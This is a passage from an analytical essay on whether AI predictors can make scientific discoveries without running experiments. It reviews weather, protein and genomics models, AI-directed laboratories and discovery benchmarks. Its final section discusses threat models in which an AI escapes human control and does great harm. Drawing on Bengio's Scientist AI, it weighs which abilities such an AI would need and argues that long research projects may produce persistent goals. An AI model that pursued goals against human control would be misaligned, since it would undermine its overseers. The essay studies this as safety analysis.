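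An oracle that reads scientific papers is like the outsider. It can learn what tends to happen in the kinds of experiments scientists run. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it will correctly predict the result of an experiment no one would ordinarily run, although it may still do so if a law it has learned covers that experiment.

### Whether the world sets the pace

In *Thinkism* (The Technium), Kevin Kelly gives that name to the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He is responding to a scenario in which a superhuman AI takes a few hours to work out how to design artificial proteins, emails orders to laboratories and has advanced nanotechnology within days. Kelly replies that no intelligence could discover how the human body works by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it. He argues that cells take time to grow, and that physicists a thousand times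 cleverer would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He grants that an AI could run simulations quickly, but says that people would still have to test them against real cells, and that those tests could go no faster than the cells do.

Kelly gives examples but doesn't estimate how often scientists lack the data rather than the idea. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives reasons to think both shortages occur. He rejects both the view that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. He asks, as an economist would, how much people would gain from a little more intelligence and what else they would run short of. The other limits he lists include the speed of cells and animals, missing data, and systems too chaotic to predict.

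Experiments slow research most when each one depends on the one before. If a treatment needs ten rounds of animal tests and each round takes three months, the work lasts two and a half years however quickly someone analyses the results. In particle physics, the limit is a lack of data. Physicists have plenty of theories, but Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists could choose between them much better without results from a bigger accelerator.

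Amodei's example on the other side is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. It comes from a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. An oracle that had read the same papers might have suggested this use much sooner. Amodei thinks that biologists make about one discovery of this importance each year, that such discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress, and that they could happen at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. He acknowledges that these numbers are guesses.

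Amodei's optimism doesn't extend to an oracle that only analyses old data. He calls that picture of AI in biology a misconception, and asks readers to imagine a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and has them run, either by controlling robots or by telling people what to do. A system that tells people what to do could be an adviser in the terms used here. Amodei agrees with Kelly that biology needs new experiments, but expects much more than Kelly does from choosing them better.

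Arvind Narayanan's view is closer to Kelly's in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on work with Sayash Kapoor. He distinguishes inventing a method from turning it into products and getting people to adopt them, and he sees a big gap between AI models and useful products. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

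Narayanan defends this claim in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who is more worried about rapid progress. He argues that a system that books travel would have to encounter unusual cases in real organisations before it could learn to handle them. Cotra asks whether a system could acquire the skill from games, code and simulations, where data are easy to collect. Narayanan agrees that if it could, that would count strongly against his view, as would truly convincing simulations. He adds that the harm a mistake can do matters as well as the supply of data, since errors are more tolerable in a tool that writes research reports than in one that spends its user's money.

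This is mainly an argument about products. It shows at most that a system needs experience of travel booking to be good at it, and a system without that experience could still make predictions useful to a scientist. But the test Narayanan proposes applies to science too. A predictor would count against premise 1 if it could learn from areas where data are plentiful and give correct answers in areas where nobody has yet collected any.

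### Sciences that cannot experiment on their subject

Geologists and astronomers can't experiment on much of what they study. The philosopher Carol Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, argues that such fields have a sound method of their own. Researchers propose several explanations of a past event and then look for a "smoking gun", a trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others. For the extinction of the dinosaurs, geologists found a thin layer of rock of the right age with unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in meteorites. They also found quartz grains deformed by a violent shock, and an asteroid impact explained both findings.

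Cleland thinks the method works because events usually leave more traces than anyone needs to reconstruct them. A broken window leaves hundreds of pieces of glass, and a few of them are enough to show what happened. Predicting is harder, because someone who sees a ball flying towards the window has to know about everything that might stop it. If Cleland is right, an oracle should be better at reconstructing the past than at predicting what a new drug will do.

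Much of the knowledge behind these inferences came from experiments on other things. Geologists recognised the deformed quartz partly because they had seen such grains at nuclear test sites. Astronomers can tell what stars contain because nineteenth-century chemists heated elements in a flame and recorded the colours of light each gave off. Sometimes the inference went further than the experiments had. In 1868 astronomers saw a line in the sun's light that matched no known element. They attributed it to a new element, helium, which chemists did not isolate on Earth until 1895.

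Weather forecasting is probably the best modern example of learning without intervention, since nobody controls the atmosphere. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on weather records from 1979 to 2017. GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures. The centre put its own AI model into regular use in February 2025. The American weather agency followed that December with a model based on GraphCast, but the agency reported that the first version was worse than its conventional model at forecasting the strength of tropical cyclones.

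GraphCast was trained on records in which the European centre had used a physics-based model to fill the gaps between weather stations, balloons and satellites, so the data already contained a good deal of what physicists know about air and heat. GraphCast also needs a description of the current weather to forecast next week's, so an AI that received no new observations could not do this job.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how far this kind of learning goes in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed all tropical cyclones in categories 3 to 5 from an AI model's training data and then had it forecast category 5 storms. It predicted storms that were much too weak, because it could not work out from weaker storms how the strongest ones behave. When they removed strong storms from only one part of the world, the model could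 still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in other oceans.

### Protein structures

Kelly's opponents had included protein folding among the problems a superhuman AI would quickly solve. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for half a century biologists tried to predict the shape from the chain. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), largely succeeded for single proteins. In a 2020 competition that used structures the entrants had not seen, its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

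AlphaFold is a predictor that ran no experiments. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from a public database, nearly all of which biologists had determined in the laboratory, often by firing X-rays through crystals that took months to grow. AlphaFold also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped considerably when fewer than about 30 related sequences were available.

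AlphaFold's predictions went beyond these data, since it could predict the shapes of many proteins that no one had ever crystallised. Kelly was right that reading and thinking would not have been enough without experiments, but people had already done the necessary experiments. An oracle with the same records would have predicted the shapes just as well.

AlphaFold has been less successful at predicting the effect of a small, deliberate change to a protein. Replacing one amino acid with another is an intervention of this kind. *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability and function* (Pak, Markhieva and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaFold's outputs with the measured effects of such replacements and found very weak correlations or none. Another predictor might do better. AlphaFold had learned from proteins that fold successfully, and very few of its examples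 showed what stops a protein from folding.

### Forecasting experiments before anyone runs them

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models that have read about past experiments can predict the results of new ones. For their test, BrainBench, they took summaries of recent neuroscience papers and made a second version of each with different results. The models had to choose the real one. They were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for human experts and 50% for guessing.

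These models had learned something useful from other people's experiments. But in each case a neuroscientist had already thought of the study and narrowed its possible results to two. A success rate of 81% is also less helpful when one prediction depends on another. If a research project needed five predictions to be right, and the errors were independent, the models would get all five right about 35% of the time, and the experts 10% of the time.

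Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the sizes of effects instead of choosing between two results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, they collected 70 American survey experiments with about 105,000 participants and had GPT-4 imitate the participants. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. It was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

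That figure is higher than the correlations between hospital records and drug trials, but the two are hard to compare. Most of these experiments measured how people answered questions after reading a short text, and GPT-4 was trained on an enormous amount of what people write in response to texts. A correlation also ignores errors of scale, so a forecaster who predicted every effect to be twice its true size would score a perfect 1.

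Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) studied AI research, a field in which new ideas make old results less useful. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* tested how well a specially trained model could predict which of two research ideas would work better in tests. On ideas about language processing, the model was right 64% of the time, while experts were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. The model scored 77% on the full set of published ideas, but only about 64% on new, unpublished ones. A laboratory could save a good deal of time by testing the model's picks first, but it would still have to run the tests because more than a third of the picks would be wrong.

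### Where simple methods do as well

Biologists can switch individual genes on or off and measure how thousands of other genes respond. There are too many combinations of genes to test them all, so a good predictor would be valuable. Several groups have trained large AI models on measurements from millions of cells, mostly cells that no one had altered, hoping the models would learn how genes affect each other.

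Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven such AI models with very simple methods in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. The main test used data from an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from the data on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of activating the other pairs.

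The simple method assumed that genes do not interact. If activating gene A doubles the output of gene C, and activating gene B triples it, the method predicts that activating both will multiply it by six. It therefore cannot detect unexpected interactions between genes, which are what a biologist would most like to know about. Yet none of the AI models made better predictions. For genes not activated in the training data, none consistently beat always predicting the average response.

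Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested which data improved a simple model's predictions. Information from a large collection of undisturbed cells hardly helped, while information from experiments on genes in another kind of cell helped more. One would expect this from the causal hierarchy theorem, since knowledge about interventions came mainly from data about interventions.

Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) later disputed part of the finding in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, arguing that the usual scores are at fault. Activating one gene leaves most others almost unchanged, so a method that always predicts the average response scores well without predicting anything specific to the activated gene. When they used scores that reward predicting the distinctive changes, several AI models beat such methods.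 That is a lower standard than predicting unexpected interactions, and the models also learned from experiments in which biologists had altered genes. The poor results may therefore be due more to the data now available than to a permanent limit on prediction.

### Discovery in mathematics

Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, because the consequences of a set of axioms are fixed before anyone works them out. No unobserved physical fact, such as the presence of a hidden acid, can make two different answers fit the same axioms and rules. So if premise 1 covers mathematics, it is false in that field, at least for physical experiments.

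In January 2026, for example, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that two AI tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's Aristotle, had more or less autonomously solved problem 728 on a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This check could confirm that the proof established the statement given to Lean, but not that the statement was what Erdős had meant. His original wording was faulty, and people had to reconstruct the question he probably intended. Tao also noted that mathematicians had already proved similar results by similar methods.

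Developers have since announced harder results, and how readers can verify them depends on how the proof is written. With a Lean proof, they have to check only that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. If there is only a manuscript, experts also have to check the argument, which may take months for a proof of hundreds of pages.

All of these systems learn from more than a fixed set of data. Developers train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the systems may make many attempts at a proof, receiving the checker's error messages after each one. They experiment in this limited sense. An oracle could have a proof checker inside it and still do nothing except answer questions. But if it claimed that blocking an enzyme would kill a parasite, it would have no program that could verify the claim.

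## Research in which AI chooses or runs the experiments

AI systems have been choosing laboratory experiments, and sometimes running them, for more than twenty years. These projects are the closest thing to direct evidence about premise 3, that an oracle discovers less than a system that can run experiments. How much each project counts for or against the premise depends on who proposed, approved and ran the experiments, and on whether the system was retrained on the results or only given them to read.

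### A robot that studied yeast

*The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes a robot called Adam that tried to identify the genes for yeast enzymes whose genes were unknown. Adam's software contained a logical model of yeast metabolism. It looked for yeast genes similar to the genes that code for the same enzyme in other species, and treated each one as a hypothesis. It then used the model to work out which nutrients should affect the growth of yeast that lacked the gene. Adam grew the altered strain and ordinary yeast with and without those nutrients, and measured how well each grew.

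Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and the measurements supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. When King and colleagues searched the literature, they found that other biologists had already published strong evidence for six of the 20. Adam had counted these enzymes as unsolved because its database was incomplete.

Adam was close to a scaffolded predictor. Its predictions came from logic, its robots followed software that people had written, and nobody trained it by rewarding successful experiments. A machine can therefore complete a cycle of hypothesis and test without being an experimenting agent. But Adam's cycle was narrow, because King and colleagues had chosen the question and the kind of experiment, and had written down what biologists knew about yeast.

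### A laboratory that makes powders

Databases list many inorganic compounds that should be stable according to calculations, but a chemist who wants to make one still has to find starting powders that react to form it. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, looked for recipes for 57 such compounds.

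For each compound, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders, by analogy with similar materials, and a second model proposed a heating temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and measured the product by X-ray diffraction, which identifies a crystal by the pattern of X-rays it scatters. Other models analyzed the pattern. If less than half of the product was the intended compound, a planning program used the failed attempts to suggest another recipe.

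The planning program was based on the assumption that powders usually react two at a time, and it kept a list of what each pair had formed. It skipped recipes whose outcome followed from the list, which ruled out up to 80% of the options for some compounds. It also avoided intermediate products that leave little energy to drive the last step. One compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen had formed poorly because the reaction passed through two very stable intermediates. The program found a route through a different intermediate, which left about ten times as much energy for the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%.

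In 17 days, A-Lab tried 353 recipes and made 36 of the 57 compounds (63%). Recipes based on published work produced 30 of them (53% of the list). The planning program improved the yield of nine compounds, including six that the earlier recipes had failed to produce. For this task, then, published chemistry contributed more to the success than learning from new results did. The comparison isn't controlled, because the planning program also gave the difficult compounds more attempts. Five more recipes from the literature might have made some of the six.

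The planning program could also choose only among the actions it had. Slow reactions prevented 11 of the failed compounds from forming. Chemists usually deal with this by regrinding and reheating the product, but that was not one of the program's options. When Szymanski and colleagues did it by hand, they made two more compounds.

These figures are corrected. The original paper claimed 41 new materials from 58 attempts, and two more after people helped. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 43 in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new. They admired the robots and thought the proposed recipes were reasonable, but objected to how A-Lab had identified its products.

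Much of the disagreement concerns order within a crystal. In a compound containing two metals, the metals may occupy separate, regularly repeating places, or they may be scattered at random over the same places. The databases that supplied A-Lab's targets contain only ordered structures, because random arrangements are difficult to calculate. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. Ordered and disordered arrangements can be hard to distinguish with X-rays, especially if the metals have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues also argued that a good match with the predicted X-ray pattern is weak evidence by itself. A chemist claiming a new material should also check whether a known material, or a mixture of known materials, would explain the pattern equally well.

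Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026), published in *Nature*, explains that "new" meant new to A-Lab's software, not necessarily new to science. After examining the X-ray patterns by hand, the researchers confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They removed another compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake. The corrected paper counts a product as a success even if it is partly disordered, so the two groups can agree about what many of the crucibles contained and still disagree about how much A-Lab achieved.

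The dispute matters to the argument about oracles because it shows that a system can run an experiment and still misread the result. A-Lab's robots made the powders and measured them, but if the software's analysis includes only ordered structures, it can repeatedly misidentify disordered products as ordered ones. The chemists who left hidden acid off their list of explanations made the same kind of mistake. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, describes a later example from MatterGen, a Microsoft system that proposes new materials. MatterGen predicted an ordered compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but the chemists who tried to make it got a disordered one.

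### Proposals that people test

Google's AI co-scientist, described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), leaves the laboratory work to people. A scientist describes a research goal, and several copies of the language model Gemini write hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in pairs and revise the better ones. In one project, it looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists picked a few of its suggestions to test, and several slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish.

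The co-scientist's best-known result concerned pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria. José Penadés and his group at Imperial College London had found by experiment how one family of these pieces reaches so many species, but had not yet published the answer. The pieces build their own protein shells and attach tails from different viruses, and each tail lets them enter different bacteria. Penadés put the question to the co-scientist, and two days later it listed this explanation first.

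*New Scientist* later reported that a 2023 paper by the same group had already described an important part of the answer, and that the co-scientist had access to it. So the result is better evidence that a predictor can combine published findings than that it can do without them. It does show how an oracle could save a great deal of laboratory time. Penadés's group tested many explanations over several years, and a good guess at the start might have spared them most of the wrong ones. But the group had already established which explanation was true, so the co-scientist did not have to.

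Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, made proposals and received the results of testing them. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After reading the literature, Robin suggested helping the cells behind the retina to clear away debris, and listed drugs that might do this. People tested some of the drugs on such cells, and Robin analysed the measurements. It found that one compound, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, helped the cells clear more debris.

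Robin then proposed an experiment to find which genes the compound affected, and a second set of drugs to test. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The first results seem to have helped Robin find it, since both drugs block the same enzyme, as one would expect from an adviser that learns from each round. But the study had no comparison group, such as a second copy of Robin that had to choose all its drugs before seeing any results. It also tested the drugs on cells in a dish, and many drugs that work there fail in patients.

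A system can sometimes do well without seeing any experimental results. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude accelerates protein design* that its Claude models had designed proteins to bind to 15 target proteins. People gave the models an initial prompt and did little else until the designs were ready for testing. More than 20% of the designs worked, with success rates ranging from 0% to 90% depending on the target. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026), 14 of the targets had at least one working design.

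At a success rate of 20%, a laboratory has to make about five designs for each one that works. If it can test dozens at once, it may not need the model to learn from the failures. Anthropic expects better results if experts give Claude feedback along the way, but it did not test that in this campaign. It also chose mostly well-studied targets, partly so that it could compare Claude with earlier methods, and proteins that nobody has studied may be harder.

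### An enzyme system found in a database

The following month, Anthropic announced a discovery that began with existing data. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria and the viruses that infect them have many kinds, some of which are now used as tools in biotechnology. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues asked Claude to search public DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases.

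Ordinary software for searching DNA databases sorts genes by features that someone specified beforehand, so it may miss an oddity that nobody thought of. An expert reading the DNA could notice it, but the databases are far too big for an expert to read. According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in 21 hours, picked out some 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed that the DNA beside one enzyme contained a long row of evenly spaced repeats, similar to those in CRISPR. It measured the repeats and searched the literature for an earlier description of them.

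Yoon and colleagues named the system ART. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene and the row of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Infected bacteria turn the repeats into separate pieces of RNA, which may mean the system can be directed at different targets, as CRISPR can. Nobody knows yet what ART does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments. Other scientists have not yet reviewed the paper.

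Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had already described one such enzyme in a large virus, along with the stretch of DNA beside it. Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeats and connect them with the neighbouring gene.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying these enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) carried the *New York Times* report on his claim that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the related RNA more than a year before the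 announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used the drafts to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. The first claim is compatible with Mestre's account, since his work was unpublished. Outsiders cannot easily check the other two. If the drafts did reach the model, the agents may have recalled the answer, and the case would show very little about their ability to make discoveries. If the drafts did not reach it, Claude and the Copenhagen group reached similar conclusions independently.

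Noticing the ART system did not require a new experiment. Mestre says that his group identified the RNA using data from an experiment in 2022, and that Anthropic credits Claude with finding the same data on its own. An oracle with access to the databases could have done this part. The records don't show what ART does, because the repeats look the same whether they defend the virus, help it copy itself or do nothing useful. To find out, biologists will probably have to disable parts of the system and see what changes.

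### Proposals that go straight to machines

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let the language model GPT-5 direct laboratory experiments. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of broken-up cells. The recipe has many ingredients that affect each other, so a chemist can't easily work out the best mixture. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures. A program checked that Ginkgo's robots could make them, the robots ran the reactions, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

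In six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The best one made the test protein for $422 a gram, about 40% less than the previous record of $698, set by an earlier group. GPT-5 beat that record in three rounds once OpenAI had given it a computer, a web browser and relevant papers, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the experiments and how much from reading. It would be more useful to compare GPT-5 with an ordinary optimisation program given the same robots and number of reactions, which might have found a similar mixture. OpenAI tested only one protein, and people still had to handle the materials and improve the procedure.

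AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, experiments by running code (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It starts with a working program and a second program that scores it. Gemini models propose changes, a computer runs each new version, and the system stores the best ones and includes some of them in later prompts. One of its programs found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied twice. (Abraham Waksman's 1970 method takes only 46, but unlike Strassen's, it can't be used to multiply larger matrices block by block.) On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about three quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time.

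As with games and formal proofs, a computer can score AlphaEvolve's attempts with little computation, so the system can discard thousands of bad ones. The score also measures exactly what the researchers want, so the system can't count a failure as a success, as A-Lab may have done. Like a proof checker, AlphaEvolve could run inside an oracle that prints only the final program.

### How the cases fit the four arrangements

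| System | Who proposed | Who approved | Who ran the tests | What the results changed | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | A logic program | People set the task, then nobody | Robots | Its stored hypotheses | Scaffolded predictor |
| A-Lab | Models of published recipes, then a planning program | People chose the targets, then nobody | Robots | Its list of reactions | Scaffolded predictor |
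| AI co-scientist | Gemini | Scientists | Scientists | At most, what it could read | Adviser |
| Robin | Language models | Scientists | Scientists | What it could read | Adviser |
| Claude's protein designs | Claude | Anthropic's staff | A laboratory | Nothing during the campaign | Fixed-data predictor |
| The search that found ART | Claude, within the databases | Scientists, for laboratory work | Claude for analyses, scientists for experiments | What it could read | Adviser |
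| GPT-5 with Ginkgo | GPT-5 | A checking program | Robots, with staff | What it could read | Scaffolded predictor |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini | Nobody | Computers | Its stored programs | Scaffolded predictor |

None of these systems is an experimenting agent in the full sense, because nobody trained the model on the results of its experiments. Gwern expects such agents to outperform tools, but the table contains no test of this. Developers have got useful research out of the other arrangements in the table, including the two in which people make the decisions.

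Adam and A-Lab chose experiments using rules that their engineers could read. GPT-5, Claude and the recent Gemini models chose them using whatever methods they had learned, and their developers had trained them partly by reinforcement learning on other tasks. So the newer projects can't show how well a model trained only to predict would choose experiments. Bengio and colleagues would need evidence about such a model to support their hopes for Scientist AI.

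Researchers have built something closer to an experimenting agent for problems whose solutions a computer can score. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) kept training a language model by reinforcement learning while it worked on a single problem, so that each batch of attempts changed the model. The model trained this way found better solutions than the same model did with 25,600 independent attempts and no further training. This is evidence that learning from results works better than making many independent attempts. The learning may not have to change the model, however, since AlphaEvolve also learns from its results, by storing them.

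### Tests of how well models choose

Successful projects are poor evidence of how much choosing experiments helps, partly because companies rarely announce their failures. Benchmarks set in simulated worlds are better in this respect, because researchers can give every model the same problem and count every attempt.

Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BoxingGym*, built ten simulated worlds from models used in ecology, psychology and other sciences. In one, a language model learns how dugongs grow by repeatedly naming an age and receiving the length of a dugong of that age. It then predicts the lengths of other dugongs. In another, it designs gambling games and is told how people think a player would feel about the result. Because Gandhi and colleagues wrote the simulations, they can calculate the expected information gain of each experiment the model chooses. They also ask the model to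 explain what it has learned, and test whether the explanation helps a second model make better predictions.

All six language models struggled to choose good experiments and to work out what was going on. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Letting a model write statistical programs and use them to choose experiments did not reliably help. The strongest models in the test were GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so the low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

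BoxingGym measures how informative a model's chosen experiments are, but not how much the model gains by choosing them, since it may pick an excellent experiment and misread the result. Measuring the gain would require giving the same model randomly chosen experiments and comparing its predictions with those it makes after choosing its own.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) contains 324 problems in which a model has to discover a physical law by experimenting in a simulation. The laws are altered versions of real ones, so a model can't simply remember the answer. Gravity, for example, may weaken with distance at an unfamiliar rate. The models could find simple laws, but did worse as the systems became more complicated or the measurements noisier. Giving the stronger models a tool for running code sometimes made them worse, apparently because they settled on a formula that fitted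 well enough and stopped exploring. This comparison varies the tools a model has for studying its data, but again not who chooses the data.

In *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), a language model proposes explanations and ordinary software chooses the experiments. The system keeps a list of possible explanations, written as equations, and calculates how probable each one is. It then chooses the experiment for which their predictions differ most, which approximately maximises expected information gain. Because the list may leave out the true explanation, the system also checks its predictions against new results and prompts the language model for new explanations if the errors are too large. The language model does nothing else, so the system is close to a pure scaffolded predictor.

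In one set of problems, the system has to discover how seven things, including temperature and acidity, affect the speed of a simulated chemical reaction. Murphy gives three examples of what it had found after 15 experiments, alongside the results of an earlier method. An error below 0.05 counts as a pass:

| Reaction | Error of Murphy's system | Error of the earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Simple enzyme reaction | 0.002 | 0.011 |
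| The same, with an inhibitor and an effect of temperature | 0.033 | 0.750 |
| Reaction with an unusual dependence on concentration | 0.115 | 0.018 |

On the second reaction, the earlier method fitted a formula in which speed rises with almost the 26th power of temperature. Murphy's system found the true law, but with a few unnecessary factors. It failed on the third reaction, choosing a more complicated law than the true one.

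One system may outperform another because it chooses better experiments or because it analyses the results better. To separate these, Murphy also has a language model read all the results and predict new ones directly. In one version the language model chooses its own experiments, and in the other Murphy's system chooses them. The predictor is the same in both, so any difference in accuracy must come from the choice of data. Murphy reports that his full system needs fewer experiments than the methods he compared it with, but it also analyses the results differently, so that advantage doesn't measure the value of choosing experiments well. Both versions of the language model receive experimental results, so comparing them can show how much good choices matter, but not how far a model falls behind if it gets no experiments at all.

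The clearest comparison in a real laboratory, and one of the oldest, is *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004). The researchers built a simpler robot than the later Adam to work out the functions of yeast genes whose roles biologists already knew. They kept the reasoning program the same and changed only the rule for picking experiments. One rule weighed each experiment's price against how well it would separate the remaining hypotheses, one always picked the cheapest experiment, and one picked at random. To reach the same accuracy, the first rule cost about a third as much as picking the cheapest and about a hundredth as much as picking at random. It also did about as well as people who tried the same task.

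That is strong evidence that a well-chosen experiment is more useful than a random one, as active learning theory predicts. But the hundredfold difference is in the price of materials, and some of it comes from avoiding expensive chemicals. The rule that performed best was also an explicit calculation, like binary search, so the comparison gives no reason to think that an agent must choose the experiments.

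Novikov and colleagues tested a version of AlphaEvolve that started from the same original program every time, so the model never saw which of its earlier changes had worked. This version did worse than the full system on the problems they tried. Both versions could propose changes and have a computer score them, so the difference comes from letting the model build on the results. This agrees with what Lampinen and colleagues found when they took away their network's experiments, although neither test involved the physical world.

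No published study seems to have separated the benefit of choosing experiments from the benefit of seeing their results, using a leading language model and a real scientific problem. Doing so would take at least four copies of one model, with the same tools and thinking time. The first would get only existing records, the second would also get the results of random experiments, and the third would choose its own experiments. The fourth would choose nothing but would read the results of every experiment the third chose. If the third did much better than the first, and the fourth did as well as the third, the benefit would come from the data, and an oracle could get it by reading the results of other people's experiments. If the fourth did much worse than the third, choosing the experiments would itself matter, for instance because each experiment addressed a question that came up only in the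 third copy's reasoning.

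## Whether the abilities needed for discovery are the dangerous ones

Premise 4 claims that the abilities that make a system good at experimenting are the ones that make it dangerous. The argument needs this premise because premises 1 to 3 show, at most, that a system that runs experiments discovers more than an oracle does, not that it is more dangerous. Whether premise 4 is true depends on which abilities one means, because "capability" covers several things that a system can have separately.

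### What "capability" consists of

In their 2025 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three properties. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that only estimates how likely a photograph is to show a cat or a dog has no such preference, but it gains one if its developers give cats twice as much weight as dogs.

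Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three properties to escape human control and do great harm, so removing any one of them would prevent most such disasters. They designed Scientist AI to have no goals and very few affordances.

For premise 4, it helps to split intelligence into knowledge and planning. Finding a drug against a parasite takes both, along with persistence and some means of acting:

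| Ability | Does discovery need it? | Would an AI need it to do great harm by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Planning | Yes, to choose a useful series of experiments | Yes |
| Persistence towards a goal | Yes, because most attempts fail | Yes, because people would try to stop it |
| Means of acting | Yes, to run the experiments | Yes, though persuading people might be enough |

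Premise 4 is plausible because every answer in the table is "yes". But discovery only requires the laboratory as a whole to have the four abilities. An oracle can supply the knowledge and much of the planning, while the chemists supply the persistence and do the physical work. An AI that does harm by itself has to combine all four abilities, or get people to supply the ones it lacks. Premise 4 therefore fits an agent that runs experiments much better than an adviser.

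### Why long projects may produce goals

Defenders of premise 4 usually argue that the abilities can't be separated this way when the project is hard enough. A project that lasts for years runs into unforeseen obstacles. A supplier stops making a reagent, the parasites become resistant, or a year of measurements turns out to come from a contaminated freezer. A system that gave up or switched projects each time would never produce a drug, so one that reliably produces drugs must keep finding ways to reach the same result, whatever obstacles arise.

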